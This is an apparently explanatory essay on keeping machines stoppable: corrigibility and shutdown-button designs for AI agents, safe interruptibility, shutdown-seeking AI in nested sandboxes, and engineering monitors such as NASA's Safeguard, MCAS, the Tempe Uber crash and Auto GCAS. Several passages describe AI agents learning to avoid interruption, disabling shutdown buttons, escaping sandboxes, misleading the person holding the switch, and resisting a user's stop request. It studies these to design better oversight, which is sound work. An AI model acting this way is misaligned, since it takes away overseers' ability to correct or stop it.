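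The drawback is that the agent acts on a belief its designers know to be false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button, and a bookmaker offers a ticket that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if nobody does. The agent plans as if the ticket will gain it 0.10, but the ticket pays only 0.80 on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.10 per ticket. An indifferent agent makes the same bet without holding any false belief, since it also values plans as if no press will come. The bet is more worrying when the stakes are physical. For example, a car that plans as if it can't be stopped has no reason to avoid lingering on a level crossing, where a stop would leave it in the path of a train.

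Holtman's method also needs a world model that engineers can edit. They might be able to find the variable that represents the button in an explicit world model, but removing the button from a language model's implicit one is much harder. If the AI represents the button, its wire and the operator's hand separately and engineers delete only the button, the AI can still take the wire and the hand into account when it plans.

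### Learning from interruptions

Even an agent that never reasons about its shutdown button can learn by trial and error to avoid being shut down. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. The car that slows down near its operator's van learned to do so in the same way.

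Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Let *h* be the history so far and *π*(*a* | *h*) the probability that the agent would normally choose action *a*. The interrupted agent chooses *a* with probability

INT*θ*(*π*)(*a* | *h*) = *θI*(*h*) *π*ᴵᴺᵀ(*a* | *h*) + (1 − *θI*(*h*)) *π*(*a* | *h*).

*I*(*h*) indicates whether to interrupt the agent, for instance because an operator has pressed the button. *π*ᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour the interruption imposes, such as braking. *θ* is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, its learned behaviour converges to what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

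Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Forcing a poor next action doesn't lower that estimate, so Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa instead uses the next action the agent actually takes, so forced actions lower its estimates and it learns to avoid places where they happen. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a path that exposes the agent to interruptions is worth 2 without them but less than 1.75 when at least half of them take effect. A path with no interruptions is worth 1.8, so an agent whose estimates include the effect of interruptions takes it forever. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from its uninterrupted policy.

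The guarantee requires a button that sometimes fails, which is a drawback for an override channel. If the button always worked, the agent might never explore some states enough to learn what to do there, so *θ* has to start below 1 and rise gradually. One schedule that the proofs allow is *θ* = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. With this schedule, a press takes effect about 86% of the time after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. An operator can press again at the next step, but a car close to a wall may crash before then. For dangerous states, designers would probably want *θ* = 1 from the start, and would have to accept that the learning guarantee no longer covers those states.

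The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so they don't cover permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe, including those that adjust the policy directly, and how to handle interruptions that the agent should prepare for, such as a shutdown every night at two. An agent that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again won't prepare for that shutdown, for example by putting down what it is carrying.

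An AI can accept an interruption and still perform badly after it. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose controllers keep a running memory of the traffic around them. When a pilot or a runtime assurance system takes over, the memory continues to update, but with observations from manoeuvres the controller didn't choose. They found that the memory then held less usable information about the task, and that the risk of collision rose after the controller regained control. The disturbance outlasted the override because the controller's changed actions altered the flight path, which altered what entered its memory next.

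They tried three designs that feed information about the interruption into the controller's memory, for example by adding a separate memory for interruptions. Compared with the standard controller, the best design cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, and it flew just as well without interruptions. The simulation was simple, with a single controlled drone flying at constant speed in a horizontal plane. Still, the results add a reason for caution about unlatched Simplex designs, which return control without checking whether the controller's memory has recovered.

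### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference the agent's most important objective instead of trying to derive it from uncertainty. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each has a weight, from *α*₁ for deference down to *α*₅ for the task, and the gaps between weights are large enough that lower objectives combined can't outweigh a higher one. In a single decision, waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so failing to wait lowers the agent's total score by 2*α*₁. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 2*α*₃ + *α*₄ + 2*Bα*₅, where *B* is the largest possible task reward. Nayebi therefore requires *α*₁ > *α*₃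 + *α*₄/2 + *Bα*₅.

He proves that under conditions like this one, the best policy in the single-decision game is always to wait. The proof holds however the information is divided between human and AI, so it avoids the problem of the projected wall. He extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create copies of themselves. He also shows that when the objectives are learned and therefore inexact, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors.

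That bound depends on the largest error in any possible situation, but ordinary testing measures errors only in situations that somebody thought to test. The second objective also uses the agent's beliefs about whether the switch still works, so an agent with false beliefs about the wiring could cut the wire and record no loss. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are feasible. Finally, an agent that always waits for a person depends on that person's judgment, so his proof that humans benefit assumes an overseer who orders a shutdown whenever one is needed.

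Hudson's transformation aims to make almost any goal corrigible without asking the agent to wait. It first gives the agent a free way to refuse shutdowns and other changes to its goal. With refusal costing nothing, the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. Hudson then replaces the reward with

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a* with refusal) + *δ* if the agent accepts,

where *Q* is the total future reward the agent would expect under its old goal, and *δ* is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. It therefore gets credit for the future it would have had by refusing, and a little extra for not refusing.

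In the grid example, suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the disabling button costs 2, and the tile triggers a shutdown half the time. With *δ* = 0.1, the agent's options have these values:

| Route | Response to a shutdown request | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Straight to the target | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| By way of the disabling button | Refuse | 8 | 8 |
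| By way of the disabling button | Accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It decides to accept when it chooses its action, before a request arrives, so that decision doesn't depend on how it interprets the request. Hudson reports that the method worked in grid experiments where standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown.

If disabling the requests lost it no points, however, the transformed agent would be indifferent to doing so. Hudson warns that the infrastructure must therefore make interference lose the agent at least a few points. If pressing the disabling button gained the agent 1 point, that route would be worth 11.1 and the agent would take it. Carey's version of indifference failed in this same case. The transformed agent also values its actions as if it will refuse every request, so it can make the same bad bets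 as Holtman's planner. The claim that the method does not reduce performance compares agents only up to the first request.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, drops the requirement that an AI shouldn't seek its own shutdown and proposes making shutdown its main goal. Useful work is a secondary goal for when it can't reach the off switch. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted software environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple off switch just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability should give the AI an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if the designers fear that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts it down when it visits. The AI therefore keeps working only while it is too weak to escape the inner sandbox and shut itself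 down.

An ordinary tripwire has to catch an AI that may be trying to avoid it, whereas this AI would want to set it off. Conitzer raises most of the objections himself. The AI might delay its shutdown while it makes the world safer for its plan, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Its owners might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the safeguard was useless. People might also come to depend on an AI that eventually shuts itself off. The scheme also falls short as an override channel because it responds to excessive ability, not to error. A car with modest abilities and a false belief about a mirrored wall would never reach its off switch and would keep driving.

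### Whether AIs would resist in the first place

All of these designs give up some performance to prevent resistance to shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting AIs to resist shutdown is incomplete, at least where it supports fears of existential catastrophe. Staying switched on helps with many goals considered individually, but an AI may have several goals, including respecting what people want, which it would undermine by staying on against their wishes.

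Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad compares this agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent believes will happen if it carries on, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care about disobeying them. Another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that a system trained not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He considers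 the existing tests of whether language models obey shutdown requests too narrow to settle the matter.

His main example of a remedy that reduces performance is a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which builds on Thornley's work. It produces agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, so they have no reason to prolong their operation. Suppose an agent in a grid can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 in a long one if it first presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent collects 100. The neutral agent chooses a length at random and averages about 50, and the gap between the two agents grows as the long run becomes more valuable. Hudson instead criticises the safety of Thornley's approach, because such an agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

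Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that resistance is likely in real systems. But his reply, like the off-switch game, depends on the AI drawing the right conclusion from a request. In Anthropic's replays, stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said about its target far more than what the model did. An override channel also has to handle ordinary mistakes, which are much more common than catastrophes, and a confident AI may not detect its own mistakes.

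Carey and Everitt prove that an AI's actions benefit its user on average if three conditions hold: the AI always shuts down when told to (obedience), the user always gives the order when it is needed (vigilance), and shutting down does no harm on average (caution). In their example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might open a new window after a user asks it to stop. An external switch can provide obedience whatever the AI's motives, because their model allows the user's command to cut the power directly, provided that this also stops any other agents the AI has created. Vigilance is harder to ensure from outside because an AI can mislead the person who holds the switch. An AI can also undermine caution by making itself so necessary that a well-informed user would choose not to switch it off.

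## Whether a monitor can do without a model of the world

An external switch can stop a machine, but something still has to detect when the machine should stop. In a Simplex system, the monitor does this. A monitor with no model of the world would be ideal, because it could not inherit errors from the AI's model or add errors from its own. Two specialists in safety-critical computing argue that no such monitor is possible.

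Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the premise that anything that interacts effectively with some part of the world must have a model of that part. The premise goes back to a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby and uses "model" broadly. A thermostat contains little more than a temperature setting, but its designer relied on a model of how heaters warm rooms. The monitor for the vehicle and the wall evaluates *h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂², which encodes where the wall is and how strongly the vehicle can brake. Even a watchdog is built on an assumption about how often a healthy program resets its timer.

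A monitor therefore replaces the AI's model with another one, and is only as good as that model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that checking an action against a faulty model does no good. The relay that was triggered by the car's own distance estimate failed at the mirrored wall for this reason.

Even an emergency stop button relies on the operator's model of the world. The button and relay represent nothing about the track, but the operator has to recognise the wall before she presses the button. In practice, engineers have to decide how large a model the monitor needs and whether they can justify trusting it.

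### Monitors with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI-controlled machine into two parts. Perception builds the world model, which for a car includes the road layout and the positions of vehicles and people. The action part uses that model to plan and carry out manoeuvres. This part is comparatively easy to check, because conventional software can simulate each planned manoeuvre against the world model, as in implicit switching. AI Safety Force Field and REDriver, two existing proposals for self-driving cars, check actions in roughly this way. But both rely on the car's own world model, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the safety check will too.

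They call a system *assuredly guarded* if its monitor uses no AI or machine learning, either to perceive or to act, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They call it *unassuredly guarded* if the monitor depends on AI or machine learning, usually for perception.

The division is strict because Bloomfield and Rushby think that trust in a critical component requires near-complete understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a large neural network. Testing can't make up for that lack of understanding. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Critical systems on airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing a single machine for that long would take about 115,000 years. Other engineers give learned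 components some credit for careful development and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit.

Giving the monitor its own learned perception system doesn't remove the difficulty. If the monitor's model contains a pedestrian and the car's does not, either could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such diversity to help but see no way to show that the two systems will fail independently.

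Perception software can't reliably check itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design that continually predicts its sensor readings and corrects its world model when a prediction fails. They admit that such a system might miss a white truck against clouds. If the sensors didn't detect the truck and the model didn't contain it, the system would predict an empty road, and its predictions would match the sensor readings until the collision.

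*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) urges developers to stop trying to make AI models safe in themselves and to build external checks around them. But it also acknowledges that perception is difficult without AI, so the external check may need AI too. In a self-driving car, the check can therefore still depend on the kind of component it is meant to guard against.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share a street with pedestrians, but not to run on a dedicated track.

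### A geofence needs only position

A *geofence* is a virtual boundary that a machine must not cross. Many commercial drones have one, but it usually runs on the autopilot's processor and reads the autopilot's sensors, so a single fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes Safeguard, a separate device that NASA's Langley Research Center built with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Safeguard is a strong bypass when its output goes straight to a relay that cuts the motors.

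Before a flight, the operator loads a set of polygons, each with a floor and a ceiling. One polygon marks the region where the drone must stay, and others inside it mark places it must avoid. During the flight, Safeguard keeps calculating *ε*, the greatest distance the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. It sends a termination signal when the drone comes within *ε* of a boundary. It sends a warning earlier, at a distance of *ρε*, to give the pilot or autopilot a chance to turn back. The operator can adjust *ρ*, which is greater than 1.

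Suppose a drone is flying level at 15 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground. Without air resistance it would fall for about 3.2 seconds and travel 48 metres before landing. Safeguard would therefore terminate the flight 48 metres from the boundary, and with *ρ* = 1.5 it would send the warning at 72 metres. According to NASA, the response to a violation can be a new route, an emergency landing or, as a last resort, cutting all power.

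The software has to determine whether the drone is inside a polygon. One of its methods draws a line outwards from the drone and counts the edges it crosses, since an odd number means the drone is inside. Dill and colleagues proved that the test for a single crossing and many of the other functions are correct. They did not prove the whole method correct, which they consider quite difficult. Their proofs also assume exact numbers, but computers round, so they ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each and checked that the point was very close to an edge wherever the code disagreed with the specification.

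Safeguard has a model of the world, made up of the drone's position and motion, the way it falls, and a map. The model can be this small because people decide before take-off which areas are safe to fly over. If a hiker later walks into an approved field, the model does not include her. Safeguard addresses only the hazard of a drone flying where it should not, as a US Navy drone did in 2010 when it stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington. Avoiding collisions with other aircraft inside the permitted region requires a different protection.

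A small model can also receive bad data. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so Dill and colleagues designed Safeguard to accept a second source of position and tested it with a network of ground-based radio transmitters.

### A self-driving car has to recognise what is in front of it

No map drawn in advance can tell a car's monitor where people will step into the road. An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a car detects a person but misinterprets her. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

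| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
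| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The car first detected her about 350 feet away, with plenty of room to stop. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her movement mainly from the new label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and treated unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

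The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

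The speeds in the NTSB's record imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have narrowly prevented the collision, and even with some lag in the brakes it would have made the impact much weaker.

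The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

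Those results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 miles per hour, roughly the car's speed at the time. The emergency braking also had its own model, since it used radar and a camera to identify pedestrians on a collision course. The case supports giving the monitor a separate, simpler model, but it isn't evidence that a monitor can do without one.

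### Overrides that acted on false data

Two aircraft systems had much smaller models than any car's, and both failed because of false data about one quantity, the *angle of attack*. This is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so an automatic system may need to push the nose down even when the pilot is pulling it up.

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) did this on the 737 MAX. After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the country's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019).

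MCAS was also unusually hard for pilots to override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any automatic command that tilts the tail surface to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that Boeing disabled one of the switches behind this interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still stop it with the trim switches on their control yokes, but if the sensed angle remained high for more than five seconds after MCAS reset, it pushed the nose down again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore reactivate MCAS each time the pilots stopped it.

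AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing, following official guidance, had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) linked similar problems to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX the following March, which killed 157 people. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, according to World of Aviation.

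MCAS had the same structure as a safety monitor for an untrusted controller, with a trigger and the authority to act against whoever was flying. In this case, it overrode pilots who were right. Its rule was simple and it used no machine learning, but neither helped when its only information about the air was false.

An obvious remedy is to compare several sensors, as the Airbus A330 already did. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes how this failed on Qantas Flight 72 in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). The aircraft had three units that measured angle of attack, and its flight control computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the other two units, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

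On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The stored value protected the aircraft from isolated spikes, but not from spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second arrived just as the stored value expired. The computers pitched the nose down abruptly, and for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond when the captain pulled back. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Less than three minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down again, more gently.

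The A330's designers had modelled the aircraft well and planned for sensor faults, but not for a fault with this timing. A monitor that compares sensors needs a model of how sensors fail, and that model can be wrong too.

The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this design limitation had changed an aircraft's flight path, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm to prevent another. Small models with several sensors can therefore be very reliable. But a monitor that can overrule a competent pilot can do harm on the rare occasions when its data are false.

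### Why emergency braking covers only some crashes

Automatic emergency braking is the nearest thing a car has to a geofence. In its simplest form, a radar measures the distance to an object ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and a conventional control law determines when to brake. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers could provide strong assurance for such a device within a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They call such a set a *micro-ODD*. An operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

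Forward collisions are only some of the ways cars crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the braking systems then on sale had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at intersections. A forward radar can track a queue of stopped cars for several seconds, but a car crossing from the side may enter its view too late. Braking could even stop the radar-equipped car in the crossing car's path.

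A 2024 US rule would require emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029, to a higher standard than the voluntary one behind those systems. Better braking systems would still address only the hazards in their specifications. Crash records from human drivers may also be a poor guide to how automated cars fail. San Francisco reported dozens of cases in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews, often without a collision for a braking system to detect.

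Installing several emergency systems, each for a different micro-ODD, can extend coverage. A radar with hard braking might suit city traffic, while a system that looks further ahead and slows gently might suit highways. The vehicle then needs a selector to choose the right system. In their July 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby thought the selector could conceivably work without AI. By October they thought it would probably need machine learning. Telling a highway from a city street is far easier than recognising every person on the road, so a learned selector may be an acceptable compromise, but it brings learned perception back into the monitor.

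### The reply that a last-second monitor needs few distinctions

Bloomfield and Rushby also set out an argument against their own doubts about simple monitors. An accident can have many causes, but in the last second a car can only brake or swerve. The monitor needs only enough information to choose the right response, which doesn't have to include why a collision is about to happen or what the car is about to hit.

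The Tempe crash partly supports this argument. The car should have braked whether its software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber's software failed because its prediction of her path depended on that classification. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, that the design did not allow for a rule to detect that the car was going to hit something, whatever it was. Two positions and the time between them would have been enough to estimate her speed and direction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

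The argument weakens as speed rises. A car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which it would cover in *v*/(2*a*) seconds without braking. If *a* is 8 metres per second squared, one second is enough only up to 16 metres per second, or about 36 miles per hour. At 30 metres per second, the car has to start braking 1.9 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle.

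In 1.9 seconds, a person running at 3 metres per second can cover more than 5 metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. A monitor that can't distinguish someone waiting at the roadside from someone about to cross must either brake for everybody within 5 metres of the car's path or wait until someone steps out and sometimes brake too late. To do better, it has to predict what people will do, which requires much of the perception it was supposed to do without.

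Swerving also needs a larger model than braking, because the monitor has to detect whether the space beside the car is empty. Carrying on is also often the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box in the road. The car's main system may recognise it and prepare to drive over it, while a simple emergency system registers an obstruction and brakes hard. They propose an intermediate safety layer, with its own learned perception, that would change lanes earlier as a precaution. The simple brake would still provide the guarantee, and the learned layer would only reduce how often the brake had to act.

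MCAS had a single response, pushing the nose down, so it only had to distinguish a dangerous angle of attack from a safe one, and it still failed to do so correctly. A monitor with fewer responses has fewer distinctions to make, but each one still has to be accurate. The last-second argument therefore works best for something like a slow shuttle bus, where braking is nearly always harmless and a direct distance measurement reveals the danger in time. The argument is much weaker for a car on a highway, and it fails for an aircraft when the emergency response is itself dangerous and the measurement may be false.

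### Writing down what a monitor covers

A monitor's *coverage* is the share of real hazards that it is both specified to detect and able to detect. Designers can estimate it from three lists. They first list every hazard they can identify for the whole machine, with the harm they would expect from each if there were no monitor. They then mark the hazards that the monitor's specification includes. Finally, they mark those that its sensors can reveal early enough for the response to work. If *H* is the set of all listed hazards, *S* the specified ones, *O* the observable ones, and *w* the total expected harm of a set, then

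coverage = *w*(*S* ∩ *O*) / *w*(*H*).

Suppose the designers of a car fleet expect 100 equally serious crashes a year without a monitor, of which 45 are forward collisions. They install emergency braking specified only for forward collisions. In nine of the 45, the obstacle emerges from behind another vehicle too late for the radar to help. Coverage is then 36%, so 64 crashes a year remain even if the braking system never makes a mistake within its coverage. Better sensors or lower speeds might prevent the nine, but the other 55 need a different monitor.

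The result is best read as an upper limit, because *H* contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. A percentage alone does not show which hazards are missing, so the designers should publish the lists with it. The table below outlines these lists for four systems.

| System | Hazard specified | When it can't observe the hazard | Examples of hazards left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Drone leaves its permitted airspace | Satellite signals are blocked or distorted and there is no second source of position | People and other aircraft inside the permitted airspace |
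| Volvo's emergency braking | Forward collision with a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or large animal | The object is outside the view of the radar or camera | Another vehicle hitting the car from the side |
| MCAS, original version | Angle of attack too high | Its only sensor gives a false reading | A dive caused by MCAS itself |
| A330 flight control computers (angle of attack only) | Angle of attack too high | One unit sends false spikes 1.2 seconds apart | A dive caused by the computers themselves |

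A similar entry for Uber's driving system would have listed pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk among the hazards it left out. Volvo's emergency braking covered some of those cases, at least up to 43 miles per hour. When Uber's system switched that braking off, the only remaining protection was an operator who was expected to watch the road.

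## Whether the override fires in time and only when needed

A monitor that covers a hazard can still fire too late, or fire when nothing is wrong. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because evidence of danger builds up gradually. Acting on weak evidence causes *false alarms*, which are unnecessary interventions, while waiting for stronger evidence causes *missed detections*, in which the monitor fires too late to help or never fires. Uber accepted later braking in exchange for fewer false alarms when it programmed the one-second delay into the car that crashed in Tempe.

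### A good monitor can still be wrong most of the time it fires

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an AI-controlled machine has a genuine emergency once in 100,000 hours. Its monitor detects 98% of emergencies and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the operators should expect 0.98 genuine activations and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of activations are genuine. If *e* is the rate of emergencies, *d* the share detected and *f* the rate of false alarms, then

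genuine share = *de* / (*de* + *f*).

Catching more emergencies hardly changes this. Even if a monitor caught every emergency, only 9.1% of its activations would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, false alarms would have to be about ten times rarer.

A share of 9% can still be acceptable. Let *C* be the loss caused by a needless intervention and *L* the loss that a timely one prevents. Intervening is worthwhile whenever the probability of an emergency is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is a thousand times *C*, that threshold is about 0.1%. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an elevator door, which should almost never fail to detect a person in its way. False alarms are tolerable there because passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

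This calculation assumes that the override stays switched on. Operators who experience ten needless interventions for every useful one may turn it off. Suppose the designers can set the same monitor to fire early, at a middle point or late:

| Setting (invented figures) | Emergencies detected | False alarms per 100,000 hours | Activations that are genuine | Emergencies missed in 10 million hours |
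|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 99.9% | 100 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 98% | 10 | 9% | 2 |
| Late | 80% | 0.5 | 62% | 20 |

The early setting looks safest on paper, but a setting only helps while operators leave it on. If they turn off the middle setting more than about 18% of the time, it prevents fewer emergencies than the late setting left on permanently. This assumes that emergencies are equally likely whether the monitor is on or off. If operators turn it off mainly during risky work, the limit is lower.

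### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the system that rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Its purpose is to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It uses implicit switching, with a human pilot as the primary controller:

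1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system, and the height of the surrounding ground from a stored digital map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5g). According to Air Force Reserve Command, it keeps pulling until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

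A simplified calculation shows why the system predicts a path instead of watching the altitude. If an aircraft dives at angle *γ* and constant speed *V*, and pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity *g*, the height it loses in the pull is

(*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)].

An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 480 metres of altitude in a 5g pull-up. If it first takes one second to roll upright, it drops another 173 metres, so over flat ground the recovery has to begin at least 653 metres up. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, 50 metres is enough. An alarm fixed at 653 metres would go off constantly during safe low flying.

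The developers also had to define "too early". They used *time available*, which is how long the system could still wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. After each run, they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. Hobbs and colleagues report that this led to a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available than that counts as free of nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 60-degree dive, this gives the system a band of about 260 metres in which to fire, from 913 to 653 metres above the ground.

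A system with more escape manoeuvres to choose from can wait longer before overriding. A related system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres instead of one. A common rule for such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then start it just before it would also fail.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. To do no harm, a recovery must not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Auto GCAS also has to stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during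 landing, and the pilot can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

The developers accepted that each of these exceptions would cause some missed detections, because pilots would otherwise have rejected the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled away from ground it was not going to hit, would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off and lose its protection in real emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the order of requirements was critical to pilots' acceptance, and that the ability to turn the system off increased their trust. It also helped that pilots already knew the roll and pull from training.

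Pilots' attitudes changed as the system proved effective. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes an Air Force safety engineer who remembered pilots objecting, "I don't like the computer flying my airplane". Later, pilots were asking him when their own aircraft would get the system. But Cremedas also cites researchers who wanted further study of whether pilots might misuse the system or stop using it, and of how their trust changes over time.

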